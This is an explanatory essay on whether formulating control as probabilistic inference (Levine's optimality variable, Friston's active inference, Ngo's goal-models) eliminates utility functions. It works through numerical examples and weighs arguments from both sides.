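# Does treating control as probabilistic inference remove the need for a utility function?

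## Utility functions and how control becomes inference

Control as inference is a way of formulating decision problems in which an agent chooses its actions by inferring which ones are probable given that things go well. It is used in artificial intelligence, control engineering and neuroscience. In the more familiar formulation, from decision theory, the agent has beliefs about what its actions will bring about and a utility function that scores the results, and it picks the action with the highest expected score. Control as inference appears to need only the beliefs, and some researchers conclude that a goal-directed agent can do without a utility function. Others reply that the definition of "going well" is a utility function under another name, and a third group regards the two formulations as interchangeable.

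### Utility

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent ranks gambles by the expected value of that number. Suppose a woman can take £40 for certain, or toss a fair coin and get £100 on heads and nothing on tails. The toss pays £50 on average. But her utilities, which already reflect her caution about risk, are 0 for nothing, 0.6 for £40 and 1 for £100. The sure £40 therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 and the toss only 0.5, so she takes the £40.

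John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this idea its standard form in the 1940s, when they proved that such a function exists if a person's preferences satisfy a few axioms. The zero and unit of their utility scale are arbitrary. Multiplying the woman's utilities by 10 and adding 7 gives 7, 13 and 17. The sure money now scores 13 and the toss 12, and the ranking of all gambles over these outcomes stays the same. A nonlinear transformation can change that ranking even if it preserves the order of the outcomes. Raising *e* to the power of each original utility gives 1, 1.82 and 2.72, so the sure money scores 1.82, the toss scores 1.86, and she should toss the coin. This matters for control as inference, which uses an exponential to turn rewards into probabilities.

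### States, rewards and policies

The usual reference for the vocabulary of decisions over time is the computer scientist Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. A state describes the world at a given moment, and an action is what the agent does. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. A reward is a number attached to each pair of state and action, and the sum of the rewards scores a whole sequence of states and actions, called a trajectory.

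Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. An agent that succeeds at this has that sum as its utility function over trajectories. The rewards alone do not determine how an agent ranks gambles, because a different calculation on the same rewards can produce a different ranking.

The distinction between preference and belief is also not always clear. Many reinforcement learning systems use a discount factor, γ, which makes later rewards count for less. Levine points out that discounting is equivalent to leaving the rewards unchanged and adding, at every step, a 1 − γ chance that the process enters a state where nothing further counts. A designer can therefore interpret the discount factor as either impatience or a belief that the process may end.

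Bayesian conditioning is the rule for revising probabilities after an observation. Each hypothesis's prior probability is multiplied by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, and the results are rescaled to sum to one, which gives the posterior. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution, p, departs from another, q. It is the average, under p, of the logarithm of p/q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as p assigns more probability to outcomes that are unlikely under q.

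Engineers have long used conditioning to interpret sensor data, for example to infer speech sounds from a recording. Toussaint, in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, explains how conditioning can also be used to infer actions from goals. Someone who knows where she is and takes as given where she will end up can infer the steps in between. In his example, a person walks past an advertisement for ice cream and has a "mental observation" of eating one later. The person then infers what will happen between now and then, including the movements that lead to eating the ice cream.

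### Building the inference problem

The standard construction begins with a generative model, a joint probability distribution over states, observations and actions. If the agent can see the state directly, the model gives each trajectory τ the probability

p(τ) = p(s₁) × ∏ p(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where the product runs over the time steps. The factor p(aₜ | sₜ) is the action prior, the probability of each action before any conditioning on success. Levine makes it uniform. Nothing in this model favours one future over another. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, call inference in such a model "value-free" and note that by itself it will not lead to adaptive behaviour. Something has to tilt it.

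The tilt comes from an optimality variable, Oₜ, a yes-or-no variable added at each step that stands for "this step went well". The designer defines the probability of a yes, the optimality likelihood, as

p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ) / α)

where r is the reward and α is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, a reward of 0 makes success certain, a reward of −1 gives it a probability of 0.37, and a reward of −2 gives it 0.14. A positive reward would produce a "probability" above one, so the rewards must be zero or lower. Levine notes that this costs little, since one can subtract the largest possible reward from all of them.

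The probability is exponential in reward because rewards add up along a trajectory, while the probabilities of separate successes multiply, and the exponential converts sums into products. The probability that every step of a trajectory goes well is then the exponential of its total reward divided by the temperature. This choice is, as Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, "a modeling assumption, not a derivation from first principles", picked so that the answer matches a form of reinforcement learning that people already used. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes it as a "mathematical trick" that makes the log-likelihood of optimality equal to the reward.

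Next the agent assumes that it has observed a yes at every step. Bayes' rule gives

p(τ | all Oₜ = 1) ∝ p(τ) × exp(Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) / α)

so each trajectory's new weight is its old probability times the exponential of its scaled total reward. If actions have certain results and the action prior is uniform, the trajectory with the highest total reward becomes the most probable one.

To infer the actions, the algorithm works backwards from the last step, computing for each state and action the probability β(s, a) that this step and all later ones go well. At the last step, β(s, a) is the optimality likelihood. At earlier steps, it is the current optimality likelihood times the probability that the later steps go well, averaged over the states and actions that could follow. The posterior probability of an action in a given state is proportional to its prior probability times β(s, a).

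In a one-step example, action A always yields a reward of −1, and action B always yields −2.

| Temperature | Action prior (A / B) | Posterior (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% / 50% | 73% / 27% |
| 0.5 | 50% / 50% | 88% / 12% |
| 0.1 | 50% / 50% | 99.995% / 0.005% |
| 1 | 20% / 80% | 40% / 60% |

With an even action prior, the result is a soft policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by temperature. The agent takes the worse action fairly often at a temperature of 1 and almost never at 0.1. Levine shows that ordinary optimal control returns as the temperature approaches zero. In the last row, the agent chooses the worse action more often because its prior favours that action. Levine observes that one can always fold an uneven action prior into the reward, here by adding the logarithm of each action's prior probability to its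 reward. That gives rewards of about −2.61 and −2.22, which produce the same 40/60 split under an even prior, so an observer can't tell from behaviour alone which part was habit and which was reward.

The optimality variable is convenient but unnecessary. Levine points out that multiplying each trajectory's weight directly by the exponentiated rewards gives identical results. The conditioning event, meaning whatever the agent takes as given when it infers its actions, can also be reaching a target state or score instead of optimality at every step. When the outcome depends partly on chance, conditioning on success changes the agent's beliefs about luck as well as about its own actions, which causes a separate problem.

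### From Kalman to Levine

Levine recounts that in 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman found that his algorithm for estimating a hidden trajectory from noisy measurements also solves control problems when the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic.

A separate line of work began in the late 1980s with influence diagrams, which are networks of decisions, chance events and utilities. Gregory Cooper and Ross Shachter replaced the utility function in such a network with a random "success event" whose probability is proportional to the utility. In *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, which first appeared in 1992, Shachter and Peot (2013) showed how to apply efficient inference algorithms directly to decision problems. This early version uses no exponential. The utilities of the woman with the £40 already lie between 0 and 1, so they can serve as probabilities of success,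 0.6 for the sure money and 0.5 for the toss. Ranking the options by probability of success gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. The idea may be as old as modern utility theory, since Shachter and Peot mention work by von Neumann and Morgenstern in connection with it.

Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, used a goal state instead of graded utilities. His planner treats actions as hidden variables with priors and computes their posterior, assuming that the agent reaches the goal within a set number of steps. In his overview, Toussaint calls the paper inspiring but says it does not solve the usual problem of finding the policy with the highest expected return.

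Emanuel Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) describes a system with default transition probabilities and a controller that can rescale them. The control cost is the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the default ones. The optimal probability of moving to a state is then proportional to the default probability times the exponential of minus the cost still to come from that state. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the default probability as the prior. Todorov's *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008) proves the correspondence, but also shows that control problems are the larger class and that only those with a particular form of control cost have a counterpart in estimation.

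The exponential likelihood appears in its present form in Toussaint's (2009) robotics paper, *Robot Trajectory Optimization using Approximate Inference*. The paper introduced a binary variable whose probability is the exponential of minus the cost, and contrasted this with the older practice of making the probability proportional to utility. Toussaint wrote that minimizing expected cost and conditioning on desired criteria are two definitions of a good trajectory that are not fully equivalent in general. His reasons for preferring inference were largely practical. On one reaching task for a simulated humanoid with 39 degrees of freedom, his algorithm took about 3.5 seconds to get close to the best cost, while a standard method took 6 seconds. Both reached the same final cost.

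Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, took up Todorov's class of problems and wrote the entire control cost as a single KL divergence, so that finding the best control is the same computation as finding a posterior. Their block-stacking experiments use this method with two kinds of goal, a conditioning event and a graded score. In the first experiment, a tower of four blocks has to move from the first to the third of four positions arranged in a ring. The program treats the starting and final arrangements as observed, uses no state cost, and infers the moves between them. It unpacks the tower until each position holds one block, then rebuilds it at the target, and it gives equal probability to moving the first block left or right. The second experiment has no target arrangement and instead uses a cost that falls as the blocks gather into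 fewer stacks.

Brian Ziebart reached an equivalent model in 2010. According to Levine's review, he wanted to learn reward functions from observed behaviour, and he attached the exponentiated reward to states and actions without an optimality variable. Levine's review then combined this work and earlier approaches into one derivation and presented decision making as "simply an inference problem" in a suitable model. Rawat's survey uses almost the same construction, compares it to random utility in econometrics, and notes that the soft policy has the same form as economists' models of discrete choice. This comparison slightly weakens the case that the formula excludes utility, because economists who use random utility models derive their version by assuming that people maximize a utility with a random component.

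### Three meanings of "no utility function"

People who argue about whether inference removes the utility function often have different removals in mind.

Some people use "utility function" to mean a part of the formalism. In this sense, a theory has no utility function if its equations contain probabilities but no separate term for how good outcomes are. Attias's planner meets this condition because its inputs are a model, a goal state and a deadline. So does active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience. Millidge and colleagues explain that active inference adds no optimality variable and builds value into the generative model through a prior that gives desired observations high probability. Levine's construction is harder to classify because its query is purely probabilistic, but the reward still appears in the exponent.

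Others use "explicit utility function" to mean one that a designer writes into the agent's definition, or that the agent stores and computes. An agent can lack one even though its designer relied on rewards throughout. For example, when a neural network is trained with one of the algorithms that Levine derives from the construction, a program computes rewards and adjusts the network. After training, the network turns states into action probabilities, and nobody needs to keep the reward function. A planner that stores a table of optimality likelihoods is a less clear case, because anyone can recover the rewards from the table by taking logarithms and multiplying by the temperature. The two sides disagree about whether such a table counts as an explicit utility function.

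The most demanding claim is that an agent lacks even an implied utility function, meaning one that fits its choices whether or not anything in the agent computes it. For this to be true, no assignment of numbers to outcomes can reproduce the agent's choices. Someone who strictly prefers coffee to tea, juice to coffee and tea to juice meets this condition, because each drink would need a higher number than the one it is preferred to, and the preferences form a circle. Attias's planner does have an implied utility function, at least when its action prior is even. It picks the plan most likely to reach the goal, as would an agent that gave the goal a utility of 1 and everything else 0. Soft policies make the test harder to apply. An agent that takes the worse of two actions 27% of the time is not simply choosing its top-ranked option, so it takes some argument to establish what a fitting utility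 function would have to explain.

These claims need separate arguments. A utility function may fit an agent's choices even if the equations contain no utility term, and it may fit them without corresponding to anything inside the agent. So an author who says that inference has done away with utility and another who produces a utility function that matches the agent's behaviour can both be right.

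### A safe action and a risky one

A single choice between two actions shows most of the differences. The agent's prior gives both actions equal probability. The safe action always yields a reward of −1. The risky action yields 0 with probability 0.3 and −2 with probability 0.7, a mean of −1.4. An agent that maximizes expected reward chooses the safe action. Because no reward is above zero, the exponential of each reward is a valid probability of success. The choice made by an agent that infers its actions depends on how it treats the 0.3. It can hold that probability fixed as a fact about the world, or revise it, along with everything else, on the assumption of success.

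## The case that a probabilistic model is enough

In the example of the safe and the risky action, a designer still had to supply the rewards. Some researchers think this is unnecessary, because an agent needs only a model of the states it expects to occupy and a tendency to act so that those expectations come true. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed this position as part of active inference. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020), which rejects the position, quotes Friston and two co-authors as writing that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". On this account, a hungry rat presses the lever because it expects to press it, and it expects that because it expects not to be hungry later.

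### Replacing rewards with expectations

Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) set out the argument in *What is value*, using mathematics that Friston and Montague published the same year with Spyridon Samothrakis. They begin by criticizing optimal control, which relies on a value function that gives each state the total reward an agent can expect from there on. Behaviour is optimal if it maximizes value, but the only general definition of value is whatever optimal behaviour maximizes. They argue that the theory is therefore circular and leaves the origin of value unexplained.

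Their alternative begins with an ordinary decision problem whose optimal policy, π, is already known. In place of dynamics that depend on the action, Friston and his co-authors give the agent a model with no actions in it:

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ) = T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, π(sₜ))

Here T is the true dynamics, so the right-hand side describes how the world moves under the optimal policy. The agent believes that the world simply moves this way. It also knows what it will sense immediately after each action, as a person knows that moving an arm will produce a feeling of movement. It then picks the action whose sensory result is most probable under its model, which is the action the optimal policy would have chosen. No reward appears in the calculation. The agent avoids low-reward states because they are improbable under its model and therefore surprising, where surprise is minus the logarithm of a probability. In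 practice the agent minimizes free energy, which is never smaller than surprise and is easier to compute.

The proof shows that prior beliefs can replace any reward function. It is less informative about where those beliefs come from, because it copies them from an optimal policy that someone has usually derived from rewards.

Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, offer a different origin for an agent's goals. A living organism's temperature stays within certain limits, and an organism that crosses them turns into something else, "usually a dead agent". The states in which a given kind of creature is found therefore form a probability distribution, and a state far outside that range is surprising for that creature, as being out of water is for a fish. They write that this surprise "does not have to be learned because it defines the agent". If they are right, a biologist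 can infer an animal's goals from the conditions of its existence, without a separate theory of what it values.

### A body that expects 37 degrees

Suppose an animal's model assigns the animal's body temperature a normal distribution with a mean of 37°C and a standard deviation of 0.5°C. Apart from an additive constant, the surprise of a temperature T is 2(T − 37)². The animal is at 38°C and has four options.

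| Action | Resulting temperature | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Lie in the sun | 38.5°C | 4.5 |
| Stay put | 38°C | 2 |
| Move into the shade | 37.5°C | 0.5 |
| Swim in a cold lake | 35.5°C | 4.5 |

It moves into the shade. If it repeats the comparison as it cools, it will settle near 37°C without ever evaluating how good any temperature would be. An engineer will recognize 2(T − 37)² as a quadratic cost. Friston and his co-authors would agree, since they say that prior beliefs absorb cost functions. They argue that the expression is the logarithm of something the agent already believes, so the theory needs nothing further.

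Looking one step ahead isn't always enough. If the shade lies across a hot yard, crossing first raises the animal's temperature to 38.5°C, and an animal that minimized surprise at every step would never set out. Friston and colleagues handle such problems with a second construction, in which the prior belief is about the final state and the agent infers its own future actions as hidden variables. Suppose crossing the yard ends at 37°C and staying put ends at 38°C. If the two plans are equally probable at first, their weights are 1 and *e*⁻² (about 0.14). The animal therefore infers with 88% confidence that it will cross, and acts accordingly.

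They illustrate this with the mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car must park partway up a hill that is too steep for its engine, so it first has to drive up the opposite slope to gather speed. Their version has 1,024 combinations of position and velocity and five levels of push. The model represents the goal only as a prior belief that the car will end up stationary at the parking place. Inference determines everything else, including the initial drive in the wrong direction.

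These constructions remove the utility term from the equations, and they also remove the explicit utility function if the logarithm of a prior doesn't count as a stored utility. Friston and his co-authors go further and claim that some prior beliefs correspond to no value function. A value function over states is like height on a landscape, and an agent that always climbs can never return to where it started. Walking and handwriting involve cyclic motion, which a prior belief about the trajectory can specify but such a landscape can't.

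That is a good argument against scoring states by themselves, but not against utility functions in general, because a utility function over trajectories can rank walking around the circle above standing still. Levine's rewards, which are assigned to state-action pairs, can do the same. An agent that walks in circles may therefore still have an implied utility function.

### Ngo's goal-models

The AI researcher Richard Ngo reaches a similar position because he is dissatisfied with utility functions as a description of intelligent agents. *On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) proposes describing an agent's goals as a goal-model, which is the same kind of thing as a world-model but represents how the agent wants the world to be. He takes the idea from predictive processing, the family of brain theories that includes active inference. These theories treat beliefs and goals as generative models, where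 beliefs mainly predict observations and goals mainly "predict" actions. Ngo calls his proposal inchoate and says he doesn't know what a world-model is.

Ngo's main contrast is between utility functions, which he calls "global but shallow", and goal-models, which he calls "local but deep". Because a utility function has to score every state or history of the world, it usually depends on fairly simple features, such as how much of each good people consume. Someone who wants to build a great cathedral, by contrast, has a detailed sense of the ideal and of how its parts fit together, but she may be unable to score how far a given cathedral falls short of it. She also can't easily tell whether she would prefer some chance of one cathedral to some other chance of another. Ngo suspects that this is the wrong thing to ask her. Great architects are great partly because they won't compromise, and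 they keep moving in whatever direction brings them closer to a single ideal. He compares this to a rocket locked onto a target, which checks whether it is on course and corrects, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

Steering of this kind works best near the goal. A high school student who hopes to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer toward it, and Ngo accepts that she must first choose among plans by how likely each is to succeed. This seems to bring back scoring, but he replies that the criteria for such choices come from another steering process, in which people keep adjusting their lives to fit a picture of themselves, such as "I'm successful".

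This may well explain why the student wants to run a company. But once she picks the plan most likely to succeed, she chooses the way Attias's planner does, and that planner has an implied utility function. So Ngo's case is best read as a claim that people have no explicit utility function. To show that they also lack an implied one, he would need examples of choices that no assignment of numbers fits, and the architect's reluctance to compare gambles isn't one. Her reluctance does leave a gap in her preferences, which is a problem for anyone who wants to attribute a complete utility function to her. One reader who commented on *On Goal-Models* suggested a middle position, that a goal-model sometimes yields a preference ordering, or a class of equivalent utility functions, for the limited domain where the agent wants to act.

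### Claimed advantages

One attraction of the view is that it uses a single quantity for both beliefs and goals. Expected utility theory multiplies probabilities by utilities, a different kind of quantity, and has rules for updating only the probabilities. In active inference, perception reduces surprise by changing the agent's beliefs, and action reduces it by changing what the agent senses. Ngo had already objected in 2025 that agents represent beliefs and goals using the same concepts, so both change when the concepts do. Someone who changes her mind about what friendship is will revise her beliefs about who her friends are and also what she wants for them. The commenter on his essay adds the case in which something important to an agent's values turns out not to exist. A model of how the parts of a goal relate to each other gives the agent some way to repair the goal, which a list of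 scores would not.

If goals are beliefs, an agent might learn them the way it learns other beliefs. Friston and Ao describe earlier simulations in which the environment forced agents through a desired movement. The agents learned the movement as a prior and kept producing it after the forcing stopped. *Active inference* (2019) also describes agents that learn their own preferences over outcomes.

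However, an animal that learned its expected temperature only from experience would, after a long enough fever at 39°C, expect 39°C and act to maintain it. Some goals have to resist the evidence, so *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals* treats survival-related priors as probably hardwired, while allowing more circumstantial goals to change. Artificial agents also have this problem. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, note that someone generally has to specify the preferences in advance, because active inference agents can't usually learn what they should do. Learning goals as beliefs seems most promising for skills and habits, where past behaviour is a reasonable guide to what the agent should do next.

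Ngo's contrast between local and global suggests another advantage, that an agent with a goal-model needn't score every possible world, but this holds only if the goal-model is incomplete. Using probabilities isn't enough, because a joint distribution over all futures gives every future a number, including futures nobody has thought about, and in that respect it is as global as any utility function.

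Ngo himself dislikes defining a world-model as just a generative model of observations, which he likens to defining a parliament as a generative model of laws. He is interested in the way many small, partial models that sometimes disagree settle on one prediction. He mentions probabilistic dependency graphs, which are networks whose nodes may contradict one another. Minimizing a graph's total inconsistency can turn it into a single distribution. But he distrusts this global measure and would like most disagreements to be resolved locally. So this advantage depends on a theory that he hopes for but that the standard inference methods don't provide.

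The last claimed advantage is a measure of how far things are from the goal. The units of a utility scale are arbitrary, so telling the woman offered £40 that the money is worth 0.6, or 13, doesn't tell her how close she is to what she wants. By contrast, two probability distributions have a definite KL divergence. In *The anatomy of choice*, Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues assume that agents act to minimize the divergence between the states they desire and the states they can attain.

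The divergence is well defined, but Torresan and his colleagues found that it can be a poor guide to progress. They trained simulated agents to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one. Six of the 256 plans the agents could consider reached the goal. Each agent scored its plans partly by "risk", the divergence between the states it predicted at each step and a fixed distribution of preferred states. Agents with a single preference distribution for the whole journey sometimes scored failing plans better than successful ones. This happened with plans they had seldom tried.

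Suppose, for example, that the preferences assign probability 0.92 to the goal square and 0.01 to each of the other eight. A familiar plan crosses three ordinary squares and reaches the goal on the fourth step. If the agent is certain of this, the plan's divergence from these preferences is 4.61 on each of the first three steps and 0.08 on the last, or 13.9 in total. If the agent knows nothing about another plan, it considers all nine squares equally likely at every step, and the divergence is 1.91 per step, or 7.6 in total. The agent's ignorance makes the unknown plan look closer to the goal, although the familiar plan is certain to end there and the unknown one has a one in nine chance.

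In the experiment, the share of these agents that reached the goal dropped sharply around the fiftieth of 200 episodes but soon recovered, and at least 60% succeeded in most later episodes. The agents chose each action by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that called for it, and they would have done worse by simply following the plan with the best score. By contrast, all ten agents with a separate, sharply defined target for every step reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Torresan and colleagues also point out that the bad scores help by pushing agents to try unfamiliar plans and learn where they lead.

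### When the prediction and the goal disagree

A more basic difficulty for the view is that, if one distribution represents both what the agent predicts and what it wants, it isn't clear what the agent should do when the two differ. A sick animal, for example, can hope for a body temperature of 37°C while having every reason to expect 39°C. *The anatomy of choice* combines prediction and preference when it refers to the states "we believe should be occupied", as does *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* when it describes goals as the outcomes we "expect (hope)" to reach.

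Suppose the animal's internal thermometer reads 39°C, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5°C. The animal uses Bayes' rule to combine this reading with its prior belief that its temperature is 37°C. If the prior is loose, with a standard deviation of 2°C, the animal estimates its temperature at 38.9°C. This estimate is accurate, but it is so close to the reading that there is almost no error for action to correct, and the animal does little about its fever. If the prior is tight, with a standard deviation of 0.1°C, the estimate is 37.1°C. The reading now looks badly wrong, and the animal sweats or looks for shade to lower it. This is the right response, but the animal believes it has almost no fever, so it will misjudge anything else that depends on how ill it is, such as how long to rest.

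Yon and colleagues make this objection in general form. Predictive theories explain action by giving certain predictions a very high precision, meaning a high weight relative to the evidence. The more weight a prediction has, the less the evidence can change it, so a prediction that works as a desire can't at the same time work as a belief that responds to evidence. In their example, someone reaching for a mug can't use the same state to represent both where her hand is and where she wants it to be. Defenders of the theory answer that the brain turns down the incoming signals until the movement is complete. Yon and colleagues reply that people monitor their movements as they make them, and can correct a reach when something disturbs it halfway. They also point to drug addiction, in which people may expect a substance to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it.

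The evidence from reaching seems harder to explain away, because it concerns motor control, which predictive theories were meant to explain especially well. But it doesn't show that beliefs and desires must be separate throughout the brain. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of processing may not distinguish them, and claim only that some levels do. *Active inference and speech motor control* discusses the same problem in speech, where a single prediction would have to represent both where a part of the body is and where it is meant to go.

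Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, still calls the dichotomy between belief and desire unnecessary. He defines desire as a hierarchy of inferences that begins with the agent's general emotional state and ends with how much precision to give particular courses of action. This definition describes desire entirely in terms of inference, but it also gives desire its own structure, so it differs from the claim that a goal is just another prediction.

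Most later work in active inference avoids the conflict by using two distributions. In the version that Torresan and his colleagues describe, the agent has a predictive distribution over the states that each plan will lead to, which it revises as it learns, and a preference distribution, which stays fixed whatever the plan. The agent compares the two when it computes expected free energy, a score that combines fit to its preferences with expected information gain. The feverish animal can therefore predict 39°C while preferring 37°C, and act on the difference.

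The separation raises a technical question, because an agent can condition on an event but not on a whole distribution of desired outcomes. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) explains that if only one observation is desired, the agent can take it as given and infer its actions by Bayes' rule. If preferences are graded, one solution is to add a variable for success, like Levine's optimality variable. Active inference instead combines the desired distribution and the generative model into a new reference function, and the paper attributes several of the theory's problems to this step.

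The claim to have eliminated utility becomes much weaker once the model has two distributions. *Active Inference* (2026), which treats the theory as a way to study agency in AI systems, maintains that it "explicitly preserves" the classical division between belief and desire. Beliefs are the agent's posterior over hidden states, and desires are its prior preferences over observations. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, likewise set out to reconcile the theory with everyday talk of desires, even though its mathematics has no term by that name. Both accounts depend only on the claim that the equations contain no separate utility term. Friston's earlier position was stronger. It denied that the agent has any distinct representation of what it wants, and a fixed preference distribution looks very much like one. Torresan and his colleagues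 don't rely on even the weaker claim, and write that specifying the preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function".

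## The case that the likelihood, the event and the temperature bring a utility back

Torresan and his colleagues compared choosing a preference distribution in active inference to designing a reward function. Critics of the inference view argue more broadly that a model of how the world works gives no reason to choose one action over another, so anyone who wants a decision from it has to add something, and whatever they add ranks the outcomes. On this view, treating control as inference moves the utility function to a different part of the mathematics and renames it.

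### A model with nothing added

Suppose an agent knows everything about the safe action (a certain −1) and the risky one (a 0.3 chance of 0, otherwise −2) except which of them it will take. If it predicts its own choice using the rules of probability and its even action prior, it gives each action a probability of 50%. The prediction would stay at 50% even if the risky action yielded 0 every time, because the probabilities of an action's possible results add up to one and so can't make the action itself more or less likely. Levine describes his own model, before he adds the optimality variable, as "insufficient for solving control problems".

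Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2023), in *The utilitarian brain*, describe something similar in people. If participants earn the same whatever they answer, they may respond at random, which takes the least effort. Researchers therefore often add a bonus for good performance.

An action's results begin to matter once the agent conditions on an event that depends on them. With exact conditioning on an event E, Bayes' rule gives each action *a* the probability

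p(a | E) ∝ p(a) × Σ p(o | a) p(E | o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. The last factor attaches a number to each outcome, the probability of E if that outcome occurs, and the sum is the expected value of that number. If the action prior is even and the agent takes the most probable action, it makes the same choice as an agent that maximizes expected utility with p(E | o) as its utility function. An outcome can be a whole trajectory, so the result also covers an agent that infers a plan of many steps. It holds for any event, including events that nobody would call a success.

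This is a strong argument that such agents have an implied utility function, but a weaker argument that they have an explicit one, since E may be only a stored target state.

### Where the value goes

Millidge and colleagues compare control as inference, which puts the value in the optimality likelihood, with active inference, which puts it in the prior over observations. They describe the biased prior as "contaminating" an accurate model. They say it leaves active inference with one less degree of freedom than control as inference, which can represent how observations arise separately from how much the agent wants them.

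The two methods don't generally optimize the same quantity. Millidge and his co-authors obtained an exact match only by building a variant of active inference that puts the bias in the likelihood of observations instead of their prior. In a world it can't fully see, such an agent has the same objective as a control-as-inference agent that sees the state directly. The bias has "hijacked" the observations, which now express value instead of carrying information about the state. Millidge and his co-authors also suggest that the value could go in a prior over expected reward, or in desired distributions over states, observations and actions together. A designer can therefore put the value in many places, but leaving it out returns the agent to 50/50.

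Supporters of active inference often describe the added part in the same way. In *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025), for example, an agent's prior expectations over observations "play the role of preferences".

Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, suggests that planning of this kind is "potentially just Bayesian decision theory in disguise", the ordinary theory in which an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility. In the models he examines, the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its prior probability. He finds this odd at first sight, because bad things can be very probable. Someone born into poverty, for example, may reasonably expect to lack basic goods. The models avoid the problem by assuming that evolution has equipped us with the belief that bad states are improbable, since ancestors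 who spent much time in such states would have left fewer descendants. Gershman doesn't say whether he finds this assumption reasonable, but he argues that the two theories are notational variants of each other as long as a theorist may choose the probabilities to fit the utilities.

In a footnote, Gershman cites *Perception, action and utility*, a 2012 chapter he wrote with the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw. He grants there that one can always write utilities as log probabilities, but adds that it is an empirical question whether the beliefs and preferences revealed by people's behaviour coincide. If they did, the theory would be more than a change of notation, because it would correctly describe people as wanting what they expect.

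Hemmatian and his co-authors argue that people often pursue outcomes they don't expect. A student who expects to fail an exam may still study on the off chance of passing, and many people have died for hopeless political causes. Hemmatian's group rejects the reply that evolution has led the student to "expect" good grades in some special sense, because what she wants may still be far from what she actually expects, and because so loose a notion of expectation would make the theory almost impossible to test. They propose a model that values each action by its expected gain in utility minus a penalty for prediction error, with separate weights that experimenters would estimate in each context. Because the weights can change with each context, the model can fit many different results, so it is also hard to test.

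They also exempt theories that give the agent a separate distribution for its preferences, because such theories take subjective preference as an input. Their examples count against Friston's early position, but not against the later versions with two distributions. However, they include Gershman among those who want to reduce utility to something else, which doesn't fit well with his remark about decision theory in disguise.

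### Three likelihoods for the same rewards

An agent's behaviour depends partly on the likelihood and temperature that the designer chooses. With Levine's optimality likelihood at a temperature of 1, for example, the safe action scores 0.368. The risky action has a 30% chance of scoring 1 and a 70% chance of scoring 0.135, which averages 0.395, so the agent takes it with a probability of 52%.

Suppose the designer replaces the exponential with a straight line and sets the probability of success to (reward + 2)/2. Rewards of 0, −1 and −2 then have success probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. The safe action scores 0.5 and the risky one 0.3, so the agent takes the safe action with a probability of 62.5%. The order of the two actions has reversed, even though the agent's beliefs about the world, rewards and action prior are the same and the designer has changed only how reward determines the probability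 of success.

*Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025), which compares active inference with expected utility in microeconomics, accepts a version of the claim that active inference includes expected utility theory as a special case when an agent's utility equals its reward. But economists use utility functions that take rewards as arguments, so that, for example, a second £100 can be worth less to someone than the first. An economist would therefore see each optimality likelihood as a different utility function applied to the same rewards. The straight-line likelihood ranks gambles by their expected reward. The exponential one curves upwards, which an economist would interpret as a taste for risk.

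Another common choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−reward)), an S-shaped curve that rises from zero and levels off at one. In the example, it gives the safe action 0.269 and the risky action 0.233, so the safe action again scores slightly higher.

Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, compared the logistic and exponential likelihoods on a harder problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several slot machines. Each machine's underlying payoff drifts over time, and random noise hides it from the agent. Trying a machine is more worthwhile if its payoff drifts, because there is something new to learn, and less worthwhile if its payouts are noisy, because each one reveals little. Piray's two agents use different optimality likelihoods, but both infer each machine's underlying payoff assuming that every future step goes well, and choose the machine with the highest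 inferred payoff.

Piray ran both agents on sets of four machines, in 1,000 runs of 200 steps each, alongside an agent that always chooses the machine with the best current estimate and so never explores. The score is regret, the discounted payoff an agent loses by not choosing the best machine at each step, so a lower score is better.

| How the machines differ | Never explores | Exponential likelihood | Logistic likelihood |
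|---|---|---|---|
| In noise and drift | 59.5 | 163.8 | 39.2 |
| In noise only | 84.5 | 196.9 | 74.0 |
| In drift only | 323.3 | 551.4 | 103.3 |

The exponential agent did much worse than the one that never explores. With Piray's discount factor of 0.95, it adds 20 times the variance of its prediction to each machine's estimated payoff, so it keeps choosing machines it is uncertain about. Noise has no direct effect on that calculation, because it contributes only a constant factor, which disappears when the agent rescales its probabilities. The agent therefore can't distinguish a machine worth investigating from one that is merely noisy. With the logistic likelihood, noise weakens the link between a machine's payoff and success, which reduces the incentive to try that machine.

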